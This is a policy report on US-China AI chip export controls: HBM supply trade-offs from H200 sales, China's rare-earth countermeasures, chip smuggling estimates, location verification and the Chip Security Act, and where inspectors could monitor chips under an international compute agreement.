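An H200 has six HBM stacks and a B200 has eight. If memory is the binding stage, the trade-off is:

100,000 H200s × 6 stacks = 600,000 stacks

600,000 stacks ÷ 8 per B200 = 75,000 B200s

Each H200 thus displaces three-quarters of a B200. At 8-bit precision, common in AI work, the B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second and the H200 about 1,979 trillion, so:

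processing power forgone ÷ processing power exported = (0.75 × 4,500) ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

The ratio of American loss to Chinese gain depends on how performance is measured and which stage limits output. When a model generates text, memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic. The H200 is rated at 4.8 terabytes per second and the B200 at about 8, so the ratio measured by bandwidth is only 1.25. If logic dies were the limit instead of memory, each H200 would displace only half a B200, because it has one large die and the B200 has two of similar size. The ratio for processing power would then be about 1.1, down from 1.7. The American loss would also be smaller if some of the missing B200s would have gone abroad. IFP puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, and at that share the United States loses about 1.3 units of processing power for each unit that China gains.

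All these figures assume that suppliers cannot make more memory, which is why IFP calls its numbers maximum trade-offs. If Chinese orders lead memory makers to add some production, only the stacks that the added production doesn't cover come at the expense of B200s.

| Share of stacks from added production | B200s displaced by 100,000 H200s | Power forgone ÷ power exported |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75,000 | 1.7 |
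| 25% | about 56,000 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 37,500 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The loss drops below China's gain once added production supplies about 41% of the stacks. That was unlikely in 2026. Samsung was expanding, but mostly for HBM4, and IFP expected no volume from new SK Hynix and Micron factories before 2027. Memory makers can also convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but that leaves less DRAM for buyers of phones and PCs. Over several years, steady Chinese orders could help pay for new factories, and the ratio of the loss to China's gain would fall towards zero.

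The 1.7 figure applies only to newly made chips. Nvidia had already used the memory in its 700,000 older H200s, so exporting them would not delay any B200s. By IFP's arithmetic, the 250,000 H200s Nvidia made in early 2026 took the place of about 187,500 B200s. Chinese import policy kept most licensed chips from reaching mainland data centres.

### Finished chips and the component controls

The December 2024 memory rule covers only separate HBM stacks, not those built into a chip. Each licensed H200 therefore gives China six stacks of HBM3E, which CXMT could not yet make in volume, and a 4 nm logic die that SMIC cannot match. At IFP's estimate of 790,000 chips, China would receive about 4.7 million HBM3E stacks, more than twice the two million HBM stacks of all types that SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026.

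The sale lets companies that need computing power, such as ByteDance, get around the controls. It does much less for companies that make chips. Huawei cannot easily move the memory from an H200 into an Ascend, and an H200 is worth more intact. In the Bucy report's terms, Washington would be selling the product and withholding the means to make it. That protects its lead in manufacturing but does little to address concerns about what China does with the computing power.

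### The case for sales and the replies

Huang has argued that selling China less powerful chips discourages it from developing alternatives and keeps it dependent on the United States (Caputo and Curi, 2026, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*). In December he warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes, 2026, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*). The history of Chinese toolmakers gives his argument some support, because they gained customers once those customers feared losing foreign supplies. Beijing's behaviour also supports it, since officials would have no reason to keep H200s off the mainland if the chips posed no threat to domestic firms.

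But the same behaviour limits what sales can achieve. Beijing can let in enough H200s to ease the shortage at its most important companies and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. Huawei was also short of memory in 2026, so it could probably have sold every Ascend it made even with more Nvidia chips in the country. H200 sales would hurt Huawei more once its output caught up with demand, or if Chinese engineers kept writing software for Nvidia's chips in the meantime.

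Revenue is a weaker argument. Selling 790,000 H200s at $27,000 would bring in about $21 billion, of which the government would receive around $5 billion. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so the entire allowance is worth less than three weeks of sales. Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, excluding China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). While memory is scarce, much of the income from new H200s replaces income from other chips. An H200 at $27,000 earns as much per memory stack as a B200 at $36,000.

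Kessler's official justification, in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, was that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". More users abroad do make Nvidia's software harder to displace. But to turn that into influence over Beijing, the US must credibly threaten to stop selling and credibly promise not to stop without cause. Neither is very credible when Chinese officials are already refusing most of the chips and Congress is trying to end the sales.

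Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, disagrees and says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking tools. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs scarce chips itself, so Amodei, like Huang, has a commercial interest. The diversion argument does not depend on either man's view of China. Someone who would welcome H200 sales to China when chips are plentiful could still oppose making new H200s for China while American buyers are waiting.

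### Putting American buyers first by law

Congress has tried to turn that priority into law. The GAIN AI Act, which failed in late 2025, would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. It also had a fair-pricing provision, because a discount for Chinese buyers can draw chips away from Americans even when there is no shortage.

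The AI Overwatch Act would go further. As introduced, it would require the administration to notify Congress of planned exports of advanced chips to such countries and give Congress 30 days to block them, much as Congress reviews arms sales. Under the January rule, BIS decides, relying largely on the exporter's own certifications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals and, according to two of its sources, had in some cases told them to approve sales over other departments' objections.

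Democrats were already investigating how the administration licensed Nvidia's sales, and they take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. The House text of the annual defence bill would put a similar 50% cap into law. Officials would still have to decide whether a particular batch of H200s had used memory that would otherwise have gone to American buyers.

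## China's rare-earth controls as a counter-chokepoint

China can counter American chip controls by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It refines most of the world's supply and makes most of the strong magnets that contain them. In 2025 China restricted exports of the metals and the magnets, and the United States dropped or postponed several technology controls to restore shipments.

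### What chipmaking needs from China

Rare earths are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. The strongest permanent magnets combine neodymium with iron and boron, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them magnetic at high temperatures. Lithography machines use permanent magnets in the motors that position each wafer, and some deposition tools use them to confine the plasma that coats the wafer. Yttrium oxide lines etching chambers because it resists corrosive gases. Chipmakers also polish wafers with cerium oxide, although China's rare-earth licensing does not cover cerium.

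Evenett (2026), in *Divide and Rule*, a briefing for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert, puts China's share of rare-earth mining at 70%, separation and processing at 90%, and magnet manufacturing at 93%. The Wire China reports that the International Energy Agency also estimates 90% for refining but only 60% for mining. A new mine elsewhere does little to reduce dependence on China if its ore still has to be refined there.

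Chipmaking needs only small quantities of rare earths, so toolmakers could probably outbid carmakers for many of the magnets made outside China. They would find it harder to replace the specialty rare earths that only China produces at scale. Most of the pressure on Washington came from industries that use far more of them than chipmaking does, above all carmakers and defence suppliers.

### From licences to a truce

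China first retaliated against the chip controls by restricting exports of minerals other than rare earths. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, as the Biden administration widened the chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, though AI logic dies are mostly silicon.

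On 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Evenett reports that some manufacturers had only about a week's stock of magnets, and the controls soon led Suzuki to stop producing one car model in Japan.

At the end of May, BIS told makers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell in China. It withdrew the requirement on 2 July, according to a statement by the software company Synopsys in OODA Loop's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China*. By then, China had agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

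The dispute escalated again in the autumn. On 30 September BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List, the American blacklist, to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Without the rule, a listed Chinese chipmaker can often buy tools through a subsidiary that BIS has not named. The rule would have added thousands of Chinese companies to the list.

China announced much wider controls on 9 October. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) lists five more elements: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. The new rules also covered goods made abroad, much as the American foreign direct product rule does. From 1 December, a foreign company would have needed Beijing's approval to export a magnet if either:

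- Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, or
- the manufacturer had used Chinese technology for extraction, refining or magnet-making.

By this test, ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium would bring a $100 magnet under Chinese export controls. The American threshold for ASML's EUV machine in 2018 was 25%. Beijing planned to refuse most licences for military users and to judge semiconductor applications case by case. It would have struggled to trace such small amounts through foreign factories, but it could have threatened to cut off any company it caught.

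Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping met near Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year and promised general licences, which cover repeated shipments to the same customer. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. China's April licensing system stayed in force.

### Shipments under the truce

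Over the next six months, China exported 33.2 million kilograms of magnets, more than in the same months of any of the previous four years. Evenett found that the United States received 9% less than its average for those years, while Japan received 50% more. The shortfall may not have been deliberate, since shipments also depend on demand, but the United States was the only major destination where supplies of every rare-earth metal fell below average.

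Yttrium was especially scarce. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that China sent the United States 17 tons between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the controls. CSIS counts another 20 tons in February 2026, whereas Evenett finds no yttrium shipments to the United States after the truce, probably because Evenett's data cover metals but not oxides and other compounds.

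Beijing suspended the gallium ban as part of the truce, but CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* found that exports to the United States had not meaningfully resumed. In April 2026 the price of gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram, while the price inside China held steady.

American negotiators appear to have lowered their aims. In October 2025 Washington said that China had committed to "effectively eliminate" its critical-mineral controls. After the May 2026 summit, the White House said only that China would address American concerns about shortages, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) reports that in June China put export controls on ten American companies, including the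 rare-earth producer MP Materials, in response to a Pentagon blacklist.

### What happened in November 2026

The two governments extended their truce by two months without settling the dispute. China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rules until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States extended its suspension of expanded end-user controls to the same date in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

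A week later, on 16 November, BIS tightened its rules on AI chips in third countries and on renting computing power to Chinese customers. China's commerce ministry said this violated understandings between Trump and Xi and warned of countermeasures. The two leaders met in Shenzhen three days later but did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

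Beijing could then have retaliated by letting the suspension of its gallium controls lapse on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. A Chinese academic told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure went further.

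### Did the threat protect Chinese chipmakers?

The record supports a clear link between rare earths and two American concessions. Washington dropped the licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume magnet exports, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the truce. During the suspension, companies on the Entity List can still obtain chipmaking tools through subsidiaries that are not listed themselves.

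The two governments disagree about a third case, Nvidia's H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States had put H20 sales "in the trade deal with the magnets", as Malay Mail (2025) reported. China's commerce ministry replied that Washington had approved the chip on its own initiative, according to Pekingnology. Each side had reason to prefer its version, since Lutnick could present the sales as an exchange for magnets and Beijing could avoid owing anything in return.

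Evidence of a wider freeze on controls is weaker. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that officials had told BIS to avoid tough moves on China, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says*. If there was a freeze, it was brief or incomplete, because BIS added 23 Chinese organisations to the Entity List that September.

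Early in 2026 the administration shelved several more measures before a planned summit. An analyst quoted in The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* said that China's power to restrict rare earths "ties the president's hands". But the shelved measures named in The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit* concern telecoms companies, data-centre equipment, routers and electric trucks, not HBM or chipmaking tools.

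The main case in memory is the decision not to put CXMT on the Entity List. BIS was reportedly considering a listing in May 2025, and AI Frontiers infers that officials shelved it because of diplomacy. That is plausible, but Japanese lobbying protected CXMT in 2024, before China imposed any rare-earth licensing, and could also explain the later inaction.

China's rare-earth controls have "repeatedly restrained" American economic tools, according to CSIS. China's threat has held back some new measures, but it has not undone the main controls on AI hardware. The HBM rule survived China's request for relief in 2025, and BIS reportedly restricted tool shipments to Hua Hong only a month before the May 2026 summit. The threat seems to have worked best against broad new rules that Washington could postpone without reversing an established policy.

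China can also pressure the allies whose help Washington needs. Japan imported 13 tons of dysprosium raw material in the first half of 2026, 82% less than a year earlier, according to Japanese customs figures cited by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026)). CSIS links China's restrictions on Japan to Taiwan, not chips, but Beijing could use the same pressure to discourage Tokyo from tightening its controls on chipmaking tools, as the MATCH Act would require.

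### Controls on Chinese AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already published in open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

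These controls give Beijing much less leverage than rare earths do. The strongest American developers do not depend on Chinese models, and the exemption leaves published models available to everyone else. The draft may be more useful for keeping Chinese know-how at home. The October 2025 rules had a similar aim. They restricted the transfer of magnet-making technology to foreign firms, which would have made it harder for other countries to build their own magnet industries.

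### Who can outlast whom

A cut-off of rare earths hurts sooner than a cut-off of chip inputs, and for some materials it may also take longer to overcome.

| Input withheld | When shortages begin | When the buyer might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths and magnets | Within weeks in 2025 | Much of US defence demand by about 2030; most new projects at scale around 2035 |
| HBM | About a year, because of stockpiling | Small Chinese output from late 2026; rapid growth expected by 2028 |
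| EUV machines | Little immediate effect, because older machines keep working | China's target was 2030, with no reliable forecast |

*From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American dependence, gives the 2035 estimate. CSIS bases its expectation for defence mainly on two companies, MP Materials and Australia's Lynas, and doubts that they can also supply commercial buyers. These dates are rough, and the dates for memory depend on CXMT improving its yields. AI Frontiers estimates that CXMT's technology is three to four years behind the leaders, but that estimate doesn't cover how long CXMT needs to supply China's whole market.

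Japan's experience suggests how slow building rare-earth supply outside China can be. Its government has invested in rare-earth projects abroad since 2011, including $250 million for Lynas. In May 2025, Lynas became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide. Part of the delay came from cheap Chinese supply, which made competing plants unprofitable. The United States has tried to solve that problem by guaranteeing MP Materials at least $110 per kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium output.

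China's threat has prompted the United States to subsidise alternative supplies, as chip controls encouraged China to do. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in American government commitments to rare-earth projects. In 2025 the United States produced 8,900 tons of rare-earth compounds and metals and imported 18,100 tons, 71% of it from China, so Chinese material made up just under half of American supply. Tonnage understates the problem because a factory that needs dysprosium cannot use cerium instead.

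Herndon's *The Rare Earth Pause*, an early forecast, was too optimistic in predicting that China's rare-earth controls would not "hit anywhere near as hard" by November 2026. That month, a CSIS analysis reported in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026) found that American rare-earth imports were still nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions, and Washington again postponed the Affiliates Rule.

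China has the stronger position in a confrontation lasting months, because its AI companies can keep using the chips they own while foreign factories run short of magnets. Over several years, the balance depends on which American control is involved. Chinese firms may replace much of the missing HBM before new rare-earth plants elsewhere reach full scale, but replacing advanced lithography could take them longer. Rare-earth refining is difficult and polluting, but other countries know how to do it and can pay to build plants. China cannot be as sure that spending money will produce a working EUV industry.

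Stockpiles could help the United States hold out until then. At the rate it bought yttrium from China before the controls, two years' supply would weigh about 1,000 tons, or about 50 large truckloads. But most of the yttrium would have to come from China, under licences that Beijing can refuse.

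## Tracking finished chips and their components

An export licence governs a chip's first sale abroad, but the chip may change owners and countries several times after that. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. Ansari (2026) says in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls in general assume officials can check end users and detect diversion, but provide no means of doing either. Tracking would give officials a list of where each chip should be and a way to check whether it is there.

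US authorities are known to have tracked only selected shipments so far. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the authorities secretly placed location trackers in shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China.

### How many chips smugglers have sent to China

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The central estimate for the number of physical chips is 466,000.

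Epoch AI reached the total from two directions:

- **Diversion.** Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI discounted these for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled up for undetected smuggling, with a central guess that about a quarter comes to light. This gives 530,000.
- **Resale.** Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives 700,000.

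Epoch AI then averaged the two distributions, giving more weight to the first. Both have a long tail of very high values, so averaging them raises the median and the result lies nearer the higher figure.

Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS's (2025) evidence included 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates adds limited confidence because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its resale model on CNAS's method.

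Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. By April 2026, US prosecutors had charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went. The evidence is firmer in the much smaller Hao Global case, where a plea deal covers 1,776 chips.

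### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification would let officials check chips without visiting every data centre. In the most promising version:

1. a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number
2. the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back
3. the server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

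maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 400 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 600 km. The chip is therefore not in China, since Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds by fibre.

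A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. A 30-millisecond delay could come from a chip in Hainan or from one in Malaysia on a congested network. A chip that never replies may be in China, in storage or broken. Officials would therefore need landmarks near approved data centres, repeated tests and a list of chips that should reply. The method also works only if nobody can copy a chip's secret key.

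Delay measurements locate chips less precisely than GPS but are harder to falsify, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS also found that chip companies could probably add these checks through software alone, at relatively low cost, and recommended combining them with a central chip registry.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a later assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more guarded. CSET rates ping-based checks, backed by physical inspections, above video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. It expects the checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET proposes that one body keep track of every chip's intended location, even after resale, and that an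 independent organisation run the servers, since a company that sells chips has a conflict of interest.

### Nvidia's position and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking proposals before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

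By the end of November Nvidia had moved towards requiring location checks itself. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to require them for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, with no start date. Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20 million or so AI chips in the world. Voltgrid News cites CSET's estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to distinguish between data centres in the same city.

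Lawmakers have loosened the Chip Security Act since they introduced it. The first version, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Representative Huizenga's office, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The text that Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June 2026, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, allows a year and makes location pings one option among several:

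- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by a US company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based location checks
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could keep a record of every exported AI chip's location and current user. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American companies while large numbers of untracked foreign chips were on the market. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

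Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. Audits and company statements could also satisfy the Act without any independent measurement of where the chips are.

Security specialists worry instead that the Act would create new vulnerabilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, compares it to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption project of the 1990s in which a researcher found a major flaw. The comparison is loose, because Clipper's backdoor exposed private communications, whereas a location ping needs to reveal only a chip's identity and the delay. Still, any added code that handles a chip's secret key could contain mistakes. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, answers that the bill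 explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. The June text is weaker, because it says only that the Act does not direct officials to require a kill switch or hardware changes, and it leaves their other legal powers intact.

### Starting the count before the chip is finished

Tracking could begin at the factories that make a chip's parts. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination. That is expensive, and hard to do for millions of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, so any tracking system would now have to rely on the factories' electronic records.

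*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that tracking chips and their components is practical because only a handful of sites operate at each stage of the supply chain. The table compares three places to count them, using Nvidia's B200 as an example. Each B200 has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

| | HBM stacks | Logic dies | Finished packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record-keepers | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | TSMC | TSMC, with some work at ASE, Amkor and Intel |
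| Units per million B200s | 8 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| Chance of substitution | High, because the same stack fits several chip models | Low, because a die fits only its own design, though a customer can lie about who will use it | Low, because taking a package apart destroys much of its value |

Memory makers would need to give each stack a serial number so that an inspector could tell whether any had been swapped, which a count alone would not show. Foundries have an easier task, since they already count wafers and test the dies on them. The packaging plant is probably the best place to start, because it has the fewest units to record and is the only place where dies and stacks come together. It could also supply the registry that location checks need, by recording which parts went into each chip and who received it.

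Comparing the records can reveal missing parts. In this invented example, a packaging plant makes chips like the B200 for three months:

| | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the plant | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| In 85,000 finished chips | 170,000 | 680,000 |
| In 8,000 scrapped packages | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| Still in stock | 14,000 | 32,000 |
| **Missing** | **0** | **24,000** |

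All the dies are accounted for, but 24,000 HBM stacks are missing, enough for 3,000 more chips. Neither the memory maker's records nor the plant's count of finished chips would reveal the gap on its own. The gap is 3%, well above the 1% at which BIS already asks sellers of some older HBM for an explanation.

The accuracy of the result depends on the record of scrapped parts. If the plant's failure rate is wrong by one percentage point, the result is off by 930 packages, so inspectors would need to see the scrapped parts or watch their destruction. The same percentage gap also represents more chips as output grows. A 1% discrepancy in Broadcom's third-quarter shipments would be 8,000 chips.

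Customs records allow a cruder comparison for finished servers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is a good reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling, since two countries' trade figures can also differ when goods travel through a third country.

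Component records would do little about the largest smuggling cases. The servers in the Supermicro case contained finished chips, so the counts of dies and stacks would have balanced. Huawei's orders through Sophgo are a stronger reason to start early. Comparing the 2.9 million dies with Sophgo's finished products would probably have exposed a large shortfall well before the first teardown. Those dies were enough for about 1.4 million two-die chips, three times Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled finished chips. Huawei's chips are, however, less powerful than most of the smuggled ones.

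The Chip Security Act would only partly support such a system. Its security requirements exempt companies that make chips but do not design them, such as TSMC. But a separate clause would let the Commerce Department demand information from anyone involved in making an exported AI chip. The department could arguably use that clause to obtain TSMC's die counts and packaging records.

### Chips outside China with users inside it

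A chip can stay at the location named in its export licence while a Chinese company remotely uses all its computing capacity. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company or belong to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would produce the same result in both cases. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude remote use, which was generally legal.

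A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could legally rent one abroad because of how BIS defined an export. In 2009 the agency decided that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere outside China will use their AI chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS decides applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".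 The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS also uses for individual chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 per H200 ≈ 760 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 per B200 ≈ 330 B200s

The threshold is far below the many thousands of chips used to train a leading model. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that takes on large Chinese customers after buying its chips needs a licence too.

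Enforcement depends mostly on data centres knowing who their customers are and who owns those customers. Officials would also have to tell exempt recommender systems from other AI work, which may run on the same chips. Hardware tracking can help with only part of this, through a registry that shows how many chips each data centre has and therefore the most computing power it could rent out. A site with 300 B200s and no links to other sites cannot exceed the threshold whoever its customers are, so BIS could concentrate on larger sites.

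## Which stage to monitor under an international compute agreement

Under an international agreement on computing power, countries would limit what they do with AI chips and let inspectors check, whereas export controls try to keep chips away from a country. No such agreement exists, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, somewhat fewer than developers used for near-leading models in mid-2025. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors.

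An export control can work even if some chips get through, and the US government may well call it a success if it halves China's supply of AI chips. But under an international agreement, inspectors who missed a tenth of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips would leave two million unmonitored, and by the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s could reach the training limit in little more than a day.

### What makes a good monitoring point

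A treaty monitor needs a nearly complete count of chips before they are running. The monitor has an advantage over export officials because the monitored state has agreed to open its plants. SMIC and CXMT are largely beyond the reach of American law, but inspectors could visit both if China signed the treaty.

The best stage to watch therefore has:

- few enough sites for inspectors to cover them all
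- plants that are hard to hide
- output in separate units that an outsider can count
- no substitute that would let a manufacturer skip the stage
- a long enough gap between the count and the finished chip for governments to react.

Inspectors can count a stage's output even if it has plenty of spare capacity, as long as every chip has to pass through it, so the stage they monitor does not have to be in short supply. A shortage helps them only indirectly, because buyers who use every part they can get have few spares.

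### Where the proposals would put inspectors

Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at the plants that make HBM and logic dies, then follow the parts through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell each other finished chips, but sales of chipmaking tools would need approval from both the United States and China. The rule for tools is stricter because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country left the agreement.

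One model for the inspections is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Scher and colleagues concede that chips are harder to inspect, because inspectors can tell little about what a chip can do by looking at it. They leave the exact definitions and methods to an annex that negotiators would have to write.

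Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for counting chips because the chip supply chain is narrow, whereas a state might hide a data centre and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors would locate each chip once, at a declared site or as it left the factory, and then use cameras or remote location checks to confirm that it stayed under watch. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the technical methods need years of development. They also warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could combine for a large training run, so inspectors might have to cover fairly small data centres.

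*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes monitoring that starts further upstream. An international body would keep a register of critical inputs, including EUV machines, chip design software, photomasks and the equipment for stacking HBM and packaging chips. Factories would log each batch of wafers, and auditors would compare the logs with shipping and customs documents. Governments could also set production quotas, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the plan assumes political will and reliable technology will arrive in time.

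Their register names EUV machines but not the immersion DUV machines SMIC uses to make its advanced chips, so an inspector who followed only EUV would miss China's main production route. The list is open to additions, and it includes lasers from Cymer, which also go into DUV machines.

The research organisation RAND concentrates on the other end of the chain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check what large data centres are doing:

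- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network cables between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

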